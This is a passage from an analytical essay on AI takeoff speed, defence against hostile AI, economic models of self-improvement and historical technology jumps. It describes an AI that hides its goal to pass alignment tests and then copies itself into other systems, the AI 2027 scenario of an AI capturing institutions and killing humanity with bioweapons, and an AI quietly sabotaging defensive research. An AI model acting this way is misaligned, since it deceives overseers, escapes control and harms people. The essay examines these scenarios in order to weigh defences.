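He also thinks that a company does harm merely by having such a plan. Other companies would learn of it from former employees and have reason to fear an attack, so they would race harder and take more risks. The company would attract people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, who would find it hard to cooperate with outsiders, or with each other as the company grew. If they got a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before their rivals could respond.

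Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable chips in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, in case an AI escapes or a country builds one recklessly. But he doesn't want AI developers to be the ones planning to use them.

His alternative depends on companies being able to demonstrate alarming abilities years before anyone can build a dangerous AGI, so that governments might act on the warning. If Byrnes is right that the last step could take less than two years, and that tens of thousands of groups could afford it, companies may have nothing alarming to show until it is too late to pass a law. But the lack of warning wouldn't make a secret corporate plan safer. A company that was wrong about the urgency, or about its AI's alignment, could cause the disaster it was trying to prevent.

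### A defender that has to obey the law

Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, assume that a defensive AI follows its owners' intentions. Its owners have to obey the law, so it does too, whereas a hostile AI can ignore the law. The defender has some advantages, such as legal income, public credibility and help from the authorities, but it might not be allowed to stop an attack in time.

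Barten and Martin distinguish five legal forms that a defensive AI could take:

| Form | What it could do | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' systems | It has few legal options outside those systems |
| Police | Stop an AI that breaks the law | It has to wait for a crime, and has no authority abroad |
| Army | Act against foreign threats | It usually can't act against its own citizens, and might start a war |
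| Security service | Act secretly at home or abroad | Other countries may retaliate if they find out |
| Sovereign, which runs the state or closely advises its leader | Anything the constitution allows | People may not accept its authority, and its own misalignment would be disastrous |

An AI police force would have no grounds to intervene against an AI that gained power entirely through persuasion and legal business. That AI's owner might also want it to take over, believing it would run the world better. Governments could give defensive AI more freedom to intervene, but those new powers could threaten citizens.

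Barten and Martin recommend several imperfect layers of defence, so that one catches what another misses. In their example, a logistics AI called LogiCore-7 hides its real goal and passes every alignment test. After its release, it copies itself into other systems and breaks into warehouse controls. Network monitoring detects unusual traffic, a separate system flags how much computing power the AI is using, and operators disconnect it before it can do more.

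The layers fail if an attacker can go around them. If an attack through computer networks has to get past three independent safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks, one attack in a thousand succeeds. But if the only safeguard against biological attacks misses half of them, the attacker will use biology and succeed half the time. Barten and Martin call this the "single domain theorem": an attacker defeats the whole defence if it can win in any one domain where winning is enough for a takeover.

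This is true almost by definition, so what matters is whether such a domain exists. Barten and Martin rate biology as strongly favouring attackers, computer networks as moderately favouring them, and most other domains as uncertain, but they call these ratings speculative. After a reader complained that much of their article read as if AI had written it, they disclosed that AI had helped. Barten said that about half was written without AI and that they both stood by all of it. The legal categories are useful whoever drafted them, but the ratings aren't based on measurements and shouldn't count as evidence.

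### Defensive acceleration

If the weakest domain decides the outcome, one response is to strengthen every domain in advance. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed this in his late 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agreed that most technology makes people better off, but considered AI an unusually dangerous exception. He wanted to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone too much control over them.

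Buterin calls this "d/acc". The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" can mean defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. A start-up programme based on the idea soon followed, and 80,000 Hours advertised it alongside an interview with him. Buterin (2024) presented *The d/acc Vision* at an Ethereum conference, and the accompanying one-day summit covered biological defence, secure software and ways to help the public judge what is true.

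One reader objected that Buterin's examples of successful defence, such as the responses to smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer, all came years after the damage began. People might not be able to respond that late to a hostile superintelligence. Buterin had a chance to answer this kind of objection when a detailed story of human defeat appeared.

### How humanity loses in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a forecast, and stressed that they were not recommending anything. In the worse of its two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races against a Chinese rival and wrongly believes that it has aligned its AI. Political leaders trust the AI too, and people trust it more with every week that passes without treachery. By the time an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world, it has captured the political institutions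 that might have resisted.

Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it decides that people are in the way. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reproduces Buterin's full reply to the AI 2027 scenario, with Kokotajlo's comments. Buterin expects AI to develop more slowly than the scenario does, but his reply doesn't argue about that or about whether superintelligence would be dangerous by default. He objects that the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests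 into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put air filters and sensors in buildings.

He starts with biology. He guesses that cleaner air could reduce the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, rapid detection and quarantine threefold, and a simple boost to the immune system 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so with these measures each case would cause at most about one new case. Constant genetic sequencing of viruses in the environment would also make it hard for a new germ to spread unnoticed.

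These are rough guesses about natural diseases, and an AI could design its weapons to get around known defences. Buterin admits that his measures wouldn't cover mirror bacteria or killer drones the size of mosquitoes, and that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous even with them. But he thinks an incomplete defence can still be useful, because an AI that already has a comfortable position might not risk an attack that had a good chance of failing.

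He is more confident about computer security. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder could do great damage, but once developers have such tools too, they can fix a program's flaws before releasing it. He supports this with a chart of falling bug rates from an AI research tool, which is weak evidence. His better argument is that the scenario's own assumptions imply a strong defence. It has 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, he says, superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

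Buterin wants people to defend themselves against superhuman persuasion with AI that runs on their own devices, is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. Not everyone would need it at first. If the important decisions are made within a few years, it might be enough to protect politicians, civil servants and some people at companies.

All of this requires that Consensus-1 doesn't already control local police forces and other physical security, can't hack everyone's defences at once, and can't convince people that they don't need to defend themselves.

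### Whose AI would build the defences

Kokotajlo agreed that reality would probably be messier than the scenario, and said that he and his co-authors had tried to keep it simple and short. He also agreed that a rival with aligned superintelligence could build defences quickly enough to defeat a particular attack, such as a biological one. But he objected that no such rival exists in the story. OpenBrain and its Chinese competitor have both built misaligned AI, and in his view they would buy up, outcompete or sabotage anyone who might build something better.

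He thought a six-month lead would probably be too large for aligned AI to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than that. Resisting the first attack wouldn't be enough either. France might have a power grid that no superintelligence could hack and still lose to an army of robots from American and Chinese factories.

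Tom Davidson was more optimistic in the comments. He thought a six-month delay might not matter much, because new infrastructure takes years to build. He also suggested a way to catch an AI that was holding back defensive technology. A company could ask the AI for the 50 most promising projects, have human experts make their own list, and be suspicious if the AI's list left out a good idea.

Kokotajlo replied that the AI could make a show of funding many defensive projects and neglect only the few that would stop it. Some employees might suspect this, but they couldn't convince the rest. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought this would be much harder for the AI if everyone at the company wanted the defences. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a different situation, but he had been imagining leaders who already trusted their AI.

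Davidson and Finnveden also discussed whether people could pay one misaligned AI to expose the others. Davidson thought people could make credible offers because they have courts, whereas AIs planning a coup would have to rely on the promises of other lawbreakers. Finnveden supported making such offers but thought an AI with large ambitions might want a big share of all future resources. He thought there was less than a 50% chance that people would offer that much, even if doing so would prevent a takeover.

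Kokotajlo's reply is convincing about his own scenario, where the defenders' AI is misaligned before they start to prepare. It applies much less to a world where defenders start earlier, or where several developers have AI they can trust. Kokotajlo accepts that longer timelines would leave more room for defensive technology. A reviewer guessed in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that most of the scenario's authors put the chance of transformative superintelligence before 2045 well below 90%.

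Yudkowsky questioned whether people would use the extra time. Chatbots sometimes encourage delusions, and he asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them before they became a problem. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own scenario showing who would build the defences, and when. A reader called Shanzson wrote *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, a scenario inspired by Buterin.

### What each camp would fund or forbid

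Buterin would put money into air filtering, virus detection, secure software and hardware, and AI tools that no single company controls. He prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", because a hostile AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. He opposes racing to beat China and is wary of restrictions on open models, since either could leave one developer far ahead. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses a similar idea called "sanctuary technology", which would keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

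He is optimistic about defence but still wants superintelligence to arrive later. He favours a treaty on the most advanced AI hardware and would not exempt armed forces, which he considers the main source of risk.

Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worries about restricting open models and about relying on a single dominant AI. But he thinks some threats require stopping the attackers, just as societies catch murderers instead of giving everyone body armour. He would concentrate on keeping the most powerful AI aligned at every stage, through international control of AGI development. He thinks this could work even if attack generally beats defence. One commenter doubted that the great powers would accept binding limits, since five of them can veto any UN Security Council resolution.

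Researchers who expect a fast takeoff have little hope for such defences and would rather ban research that could lead to a hostile superintelligence, by force if necessary. Herd, who takes a position in between, told Barten and Martin that defences like Buterin's might work against AGI but not against a truly superhuman strategist. He expected the defences to provide months to years of safety, which could still be crucial.

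A treaty and a programme of defence would need some of the same equipment. Buterin points out that the technology that secures chips against attackers would also help inspectors check that countries were keeping to an agreement on AI hardware.

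## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

How long defences like Buterin's could hold depends partly on how quickly AI improves, and therefore on how much each generation of AI speeds up research on the next. Economists have studied a similar feedback for decades, in which inventions help people make more inventions, and several researchers have adapted their equations to AI. The equations show what someone has to assume to expect a fast takeoff, but not when a takeoff will start.

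### The standard model

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research improves a technology. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, applies it to software:

dA/dt = θ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of software, meaning how much useful work AI gets from a given number of chips. E is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how much harder improvements are to find as software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, θ × E^λ × A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, software that is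 four times as good grows half as fast.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort, so E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Researchers usually compare λ and β by their ratio, r = λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If r is exactly 1, software doubles at regular intervals. The model quantifies Bostrom's relation between optimisation power and recalcitrance.

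In this model, each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

| | Accelerating case: λ = 1, β = 0.5, r = 2 | Slowing case: λ = 1, β = 2, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 4.2 months | 12 months |
| Third doubling | 3 months | 24 months |
| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 20 months in total | 511 years in total |

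In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 20 months. In the slowing case, software keeps improving forever by the same absolute amount each month, so each month's gain is a smaller fraction of the total.

### What limits do to the accelerating case

Software cannot improve without limit. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) account for this by lowering r by the same amount with every doubling, until r reaches zero at the best possible software.

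Suppose software in the accelerating case can improve at most a millionfold from its starting point. Under Davidson and Houlden's rule, it still improves a thousandfold in about 22 months, and the fastest doublings take about 18 days each. Progress then slows, and the eighteenth doubling takes more than nine months. A limit prevents infinite growth, but if it is far enough away, most of the rapid improvement still happens.

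Training new models also takes time. Without any limit, the twenty-first doubling in the accelerating case would take four hours, but developers need weeks or months to train a large model. Davidson and Houlden suggest that developers would use some of their software gains to shorten training runs rather than to make AI more capable. With this correction, the infinite series of doublings takes about 29 months instead of 20. In Davidson and Houlden's own simulations, the correction hardly changed the results.

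### Estimates of r

r is roughly the number of times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. If research effort and software both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, so researchers can estimate it from work already done.

The best data Epoch AI found came from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes and record how much stronger the program becomes. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of tests and converted the gains in playing strength into equivalent gains in computing time. This gave an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 1.1.

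Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The central estimate of r was above 1 in all four, but none of the results was statistically significant. Each estimate also relied on a single average growth rate, and Epoch AI had to measure effort by counting the authors publishing on the subject. For the whole American economy, an earlier study had estimated an r of about 0.32, and Epoch AI's replication gave 0.25. So research seems to yield much more in software than in most fields, but it isn't clear that it yields enough for an explosion.

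Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's figure for computer vision and adjust it for how a software-only explosion would differ from the past:

| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (computer vision) | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
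| Researchers can no longer find easy gains on ever larger clusters | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The final estimate of 1.2 is above 1, but almost every adjustment behind it is larger than that difference. Without the adjustment for improvements made after the main training run, for example, the estimate would be about 0.8. Because the estimate is so uncertain, Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

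They then simulate a company whose AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. They guess that this would at first make software progress about eight times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a range of two to 32 times. They also guess that software could improve by a further six to 16 orders of magnitude. They base part of that guess on people, who seem to learn from far less computation than AI does.

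Across thousands of combinations of these values, AI makes more than three years of progress within one year in about 60% of simulations, and more than ten years in about 20%. A year of progress here means the total progress AI has recently made per year, from better chips as well as better software. Davidson and Houlden call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

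Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also found that estimates of r for vision, reinforcement learning and language models fall on both sides of 1 and have very wide ranges. They think the data are the problem, because nobody measures research effort or software progress well. Better statistical methods applied to the same data probably won't settle whether r is above 1.

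### Whether experiments hold research back

The main objection to these models is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. A million automated researchers might produce many proposals and then have to wait for chips to test them. If the number of chips is fixed, extra thinking may soon add very little to progress.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. In the usual formula, with labour L and computing power C equally important at the start, research effort is

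E = [½ L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

when σ isn't 1. When σ is 1, effort is the square root of L × C. The table shows what happens to effort if labour increases and computing power stays the same.

| σ | Effort with 100 times as much labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |

If σ is below 1, a software-only explosion can't last. Research effort approaches a ceiling while improvements keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows however large λ is. If σ is above 1, labour can increasingly replace experiments, and whether progress accelerates depends, as before, on r = λ/β.

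Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1, so only labour's share of the credit for progress counts towards the feedback. They set that share at one half, which cuts r from 2 to 1 in the accelerating case. Software then keeps doubling every six months, without accelerating. A σ of 0.5 would make progress slow down from the start.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues including both Whitfill and Wu, describes the results as inconclusive.

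Other evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. That suggests experiments are valuable, but it doesn't show that they are irreplaceable. In interviews for *AI 2027*, AI researchers guessed that they would make progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. If so, they could replace a lot of computing power with better planning and smaller tests. But these researchers were imagining their present teams with fewer chips, and automation could give a company hundreds of times as much labour for each chip. The value of σ could be quite different under those conditions, which nobody has experienced.

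Better algorithms might also need larger clusters to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which, once the software has outgrown the computing power available for training, new algorithms add nothing until more chips arrive. Much past progress in algorithms does seem to have worked best at large scale. But researchers may have looked for ideas that suit large clusters because they expected clusters to keep growing. If AI had to work with a fixed number of chips, it might find ideas that suit small clusters.

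Companies could test this directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, using AI for the labour if people cost too much. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Whether acceleration has begun

Tom Cunningham works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. He and eight co-authors ask whether AI progress has reached "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They avoid asking whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because people use that term for anything from slight assistance to full automation.

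Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this, which is that the product of three quantities has to be greater than 1. The quantities are the return to research, the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the extra capability that comes from better algorithms.

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and estimate the third quantity at 6.5. The condition then holds if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart.

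Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a rough estimate of what AI has achieved so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model from February 2025, when AI sped up engineers' work little, if at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

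This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year instead of threefold. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, below their 9%. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, AI would just about have reached the 15% threshold over those points.

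Other considerations make an acceleration less likely. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, because it comes from people's estimates of their own productivity. Research output also rises less than the speed of individual tasks, since labour is only one of its inputs. Companies now use much more computing power for AI that helps with research, so research effort may be growing faster than threefold a year. If so, the return to research would be lower and the threshold higher.

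In a July 2026 note (METR, 2026), Cunningham and Whitfill described their calculation as "very loose" and a first draft. They could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Even if the condition holds for a while, AI might speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues imagine training that depends on two processes, each using half of the computing power. If AI eliminated the computing needed for one and left the other unchanged, training would be only twice as efficient, and progress would speed up and then stall.

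Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. AI could keep improving at tasks with answers that computers can check, such as making code run faster, without gaining the judgement needed for most other work. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a closely related threshold as a reproduction number, like k in Fermi's reactor. On this account, the tipping point depends on the whole research process and doesn't correspond to any particular level of intelligence. The same AI might therefore start an intelligence explosion at a company with plenty of chips for experiments but not at one without them.

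### Feedback through chips and money

An explosion driven by software alone requires the strongest conditions, because it leaves out the ways better AI could also help people design chips and earn the money to buy them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) added these feedback loops to the standard model. In a simple simulation, AI that did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produced infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this if automation spread quickly enough.

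The loops can therefore cause an explosion together even when none could alone. But factories and power stations take years to build, so Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop. An acceleration that relied on the economic loops would give governments and rival companies more warning.

### Where the camps fall

People in the different camps could agree on the equation and disagree about its values. This table matches some of their views to rough assumptions:

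| Assumptions | What happens | Whose view it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| r well above 1, distant limits, little need for experiments | Decades of progress or more within months | Yudkowsky and Bostrom |
| r somewhat above 1, with limits or chips slowing progress later | Several years of progress within one year | Greenblatt |
| r below 1 for software alone, but strong feedback through chips and the economy | Acceleration over several years | Christiano and Hanson |
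| r below 1, or σ below 1, with weak feedback elsewhere | A boost that fades | Erdil and Barnett |

The match is loose because most of these people never stated a value for r. Davidson and Houlden estimate that chips and software together have recently improved by about one order of magnitude per year, so Greenblatt's five or six orders of magnitude within a year of full automation would equal five or six years of progress at that rate. Davidson and Houlden also report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

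A rough calculation from Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would be faster than the typical forecast behind *AI 2027*. They consider their view more conservative than that of Bostrom, who found a transition of days or weeks plausible.

The essay *Lossy self-improvement* is closer to the sceptical end. It predicts that AI will become central to AI development, but friction will keep progress nearer to linear than exponential. As developers add more AI agents and computing power, more of the work is wasted or repeated. In the model, this would mean a low λ. The essay still expects AI to bring changes large enough to destabilise society within a few years.

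Byrnes doesn't fit the table because he expects a new kind of AI, and estimates of r from existing software may have little bearing on it. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this gap. They say 30 years of progress in one year would require either an improvement of about 30 orders of magnitude or a major change of approach, and they think the change of approach is more likely.

The optimists are missing for a different reason. Drexler's account of AI as services and Barak's argument about relative power don't require slow progress, so both are compatible with a high r.

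### Speed and danger as separate inputs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models both takeoff speed and the risk of catastrophe. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built his own model but took its scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. In that scenario, three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

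Gan adds assumptions to turn this scenario into equations. Computing power doubles every six months, and each company spends half of its share on making AI more capable and 5% on safety. Quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its speed (an elasticity of 0.5). As AI improves, the same amount of computing power produces up to ten times as much progress. The companies take about 15 months to get halfway to the final level of capability, and three more months to get the rest of the way.

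In this model, if all three companies had to follow a common limit that suited them as a group, the takeoff would slow down and last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall sharply, to about 4%.

But Gan chose the 75% in advance and fitted the equations to it, rather than deriving it from the speed of the takeoff. He also runs the model with a 25% chance and the same 18-month takeoff, and says his numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the risk.

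Much of the benefit of delay in Gan's main calculation also follows from assuming that better AI makes capability research up to ten times as productive but doesn't make safety research any more productive. Each extra month therefore gives people time to learn things that AI can't help them learn faster. Barak and Drexler would question this assumption, because they expect AI to do much of the work of making AI safe. If it did, a fast takeoff could speed up safety research too.

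*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same model to study a pause agreed by two countries. One country starts six months behind, and about 81% of its initial progress comes from copying the leader. If only the leader stopped, the follower would have less and less to copy and would need 12 months to catch up. If both countries paused, computing power would keep growing, so after two years the follower could secretly break the agreement and catch up in less than six months. The leader would then have less time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start.

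### Why takeoff speed doesn't decide whether defence works

Suppose a rogue AI has the best software in the world and 1% of the computing power, while the defenders have the other 99%. If the defenders have equally good software, their advantage is 99 to one however fast the takeoff is. Suppose instead that their software is three months behind, and that an AI's strength is proportional to its software multiplied by its computing power. The defenders' advantage then depends on which of the two worked cases the world is in:

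| Months after the start | Defenders' advantage, accelerating case | Defenders' advantage, slowing case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72 to 1 | 66 to 1 |
| 15 | 41 to 1 | 85 to 1 |
| 18 | 20 to 1 | 87 to 1 |
| 20 | 1.9 to 1 | 88 to 1 |

In the accelerating case, a three-month lead hardly matters at first but is almost decisive by month 20. This is the strongest reason to care about r when thinking about defence, and it supports Kokotajlo's worry about defenders who are a few months behind.

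The outcome still depends on k, the ratio of resources needed for defence to those needed for attack, which the research equation does not determine. If k is 1, the defenders win at every point in the table. If k is 10, they lose only in the accelerating case, shortly before month 20. If k is 100, they lose at every point, and would lose even with equally good software.

The equation also leaves out who controls the AI and whether it is aligned. If the defenders had the best software and a rogue AI were three months behind, rapid progress would make the defenders safer. Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses to understand new systems or check that they are safe, so their results show how fast AI could improve if people chose not to slow it down.

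## What the history of technology and of war suggests

Researchers have looked to history for evidence on how often technologies leap ahead of expectations and whether new weapons tend to help attackers or defenders, since equations for AI research don't address either question.

### How often technologies jump ahead

In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), Katja Grace, Daniel Kokotajlo and two colleagues studied 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the strength of chess programs.

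The group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. An invention that takes it to 800 today makes 100 years of progress in five, so it arrives 95 years early. The group calls a jump large if it equals at least 100 years of progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point obviously broke it.

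They found 88 jumps of ten years or more, spread over 20 of the 38 trends, but in most cases the earlier trend was unclear. Only ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust. These events include the first Egyptian pyramid, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic and the first intercontinental missile.

Nuclear weapons caused one of the biggest jumps. According to Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), explosives took about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of the same weight of TNT. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

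The jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons looks much smaller when measured by cost. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, although the evidence is weak. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that nuclear and ordinary explosives of equal power cost about the same during the Second World War, and that by 1950 nuclear bombing cost about a tenth as much as firebombing.

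AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the difference arises because people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, so they find many small ones and progress is smooth. Christiano expects AI to improve smoothly for much the same reason.

The wider data fit this explanation. Trends in product features, such as ship size, had 4.6 jumps on average, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. One of the ten large jumps came from the SS Great Eastern, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and apparently never filled its cargo holds.

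But a smooth trend in cost would not have helped anyone defend a city in 1945, when atomic bombs suddenly made it possible for a single aircraft to destroy one. A few years earlier, even most physicists had thought such weapons impossible.

### What the jumps imply for AI

Gradualists use this record as a base rate. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* cites Grace's examples as evidence that technologies usually progress smoothly, and adds a graph of British GDP on which the Industrial Revolution is part of a smooth curve. In the AI Impacts data, the average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump. The study included two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in recognising images, and neither jumped ahead by even ten years' worth of progress.

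People who expect a fast takeoff can answer that jumps do happen and that one would be enough. Grace herself concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought. On average, large and robust jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend.

Yudkowsky's best-known nuclear comparison doesn't depend on this count. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the comparison is about the chain reaction in a reactor like Fermi's, not about how powerful bombs were compared with earlier explosives.

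The figures also depend on which trends the researchers chose. AI Impacts (2019) had no formal procedure for choosing them and deliberately looked for technologies that might have jumped. A random sample would probably contain fewer jumps, so the group treats its results as a loose upper bound. But it studied some trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods.

Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve expected from past progress. Measured against exponential growth in ship size, the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the size of British warships had been following a steeper curve, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and against that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. Similarly, an intelligence explosion might not count as a jump if AI progress had already been accelerating towards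 it.

A more serious problem is that the gradualists' base rate counts only enormous jumps. Greenblatt's forecast implies that AI would make five or six years of progress in the year after full automation, which would put it only four or five years ahead of its trend. A jump of that size could decide who controls the world, but it would be too small to count even among the 88 jumps.

Changes in the pace of progress are more common than sudden jumps and are a better comparison for takeoff. Around the time of the first jet-powered car, the annual rise in the land speed record went from 1.8 miles per hour to 164. Yet when AI Impacts measured the record against a single straight line, it found no jump worth more than ten years of progress. Grace counted fairly sharp changes of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, though she described this as a quick observation that somebody should check.

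Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which flew in 1903. Yudkowsky remarked that the brothers' earlier prototypes weren't planes that flew 80% slower. In a discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano said that the plane had to become much better before it was important, and that flying became more of an industry as planes improved.

Grace's data give each of them some support. Planes improved for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly far enough. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner and about 350 years ahead of the trend. Anyone following the range of planes could have predicted the jump, but someone watching only the speed of Atlantic crossings would have had no warning. In the same way, AI's ability to defeat people could improve steadily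 for years but make no visible difference until it is enough to win.

### Whether new technology favours attackers

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that even technological revolutions have hardly changed the balance between attack and defence. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers haven't taken over the world, and no country has gained a decisive advantage through hacking. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's people killed in war each year had almost no long-term trend from 1400 to 2013, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes.

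Tabarrok tentatively explains this by pointing out that attackers have to defend themselves too. Invaders must hold the land they conquer, and hackers must protect their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore gives each side new opportunities to attack and new attacks to defend against.

*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* adds that defenders adjust their spending. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, its owner would pay for any defence that cost less than the carrier. This makes the carrier more likely to survive, but it doesn't make defence cheap. A $1 billion defence would be worth buying even though it cost 100,000 times as much as the attack.

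Several readers thought Tabarrok had measured the wrong thing. Ben Stewart gave examples of military technologies that seemed to change the balance. Castles helped defenders until cannons could break them, machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders in the First World War, and tanks helped attackers. He agreed that such changes don't necessarily make wars more frequent or more intense, but this means that death rates can't show whether the balance has changed.

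Cullen O'Keefe similarly argues in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (2024) that easier attack might cause more wars, but stronger defence might make each war longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. In a 1997 draft, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, the political scientist James Fearon argued that, contrary to the usual view, easier attack has historically led to less war. One possible reason is that easier attack makes the result of a war harder to predict, so cautious leaders avoid starting one. Because these effects work in opposite directions, war deaths could stay flat even when the balance changes greatly.

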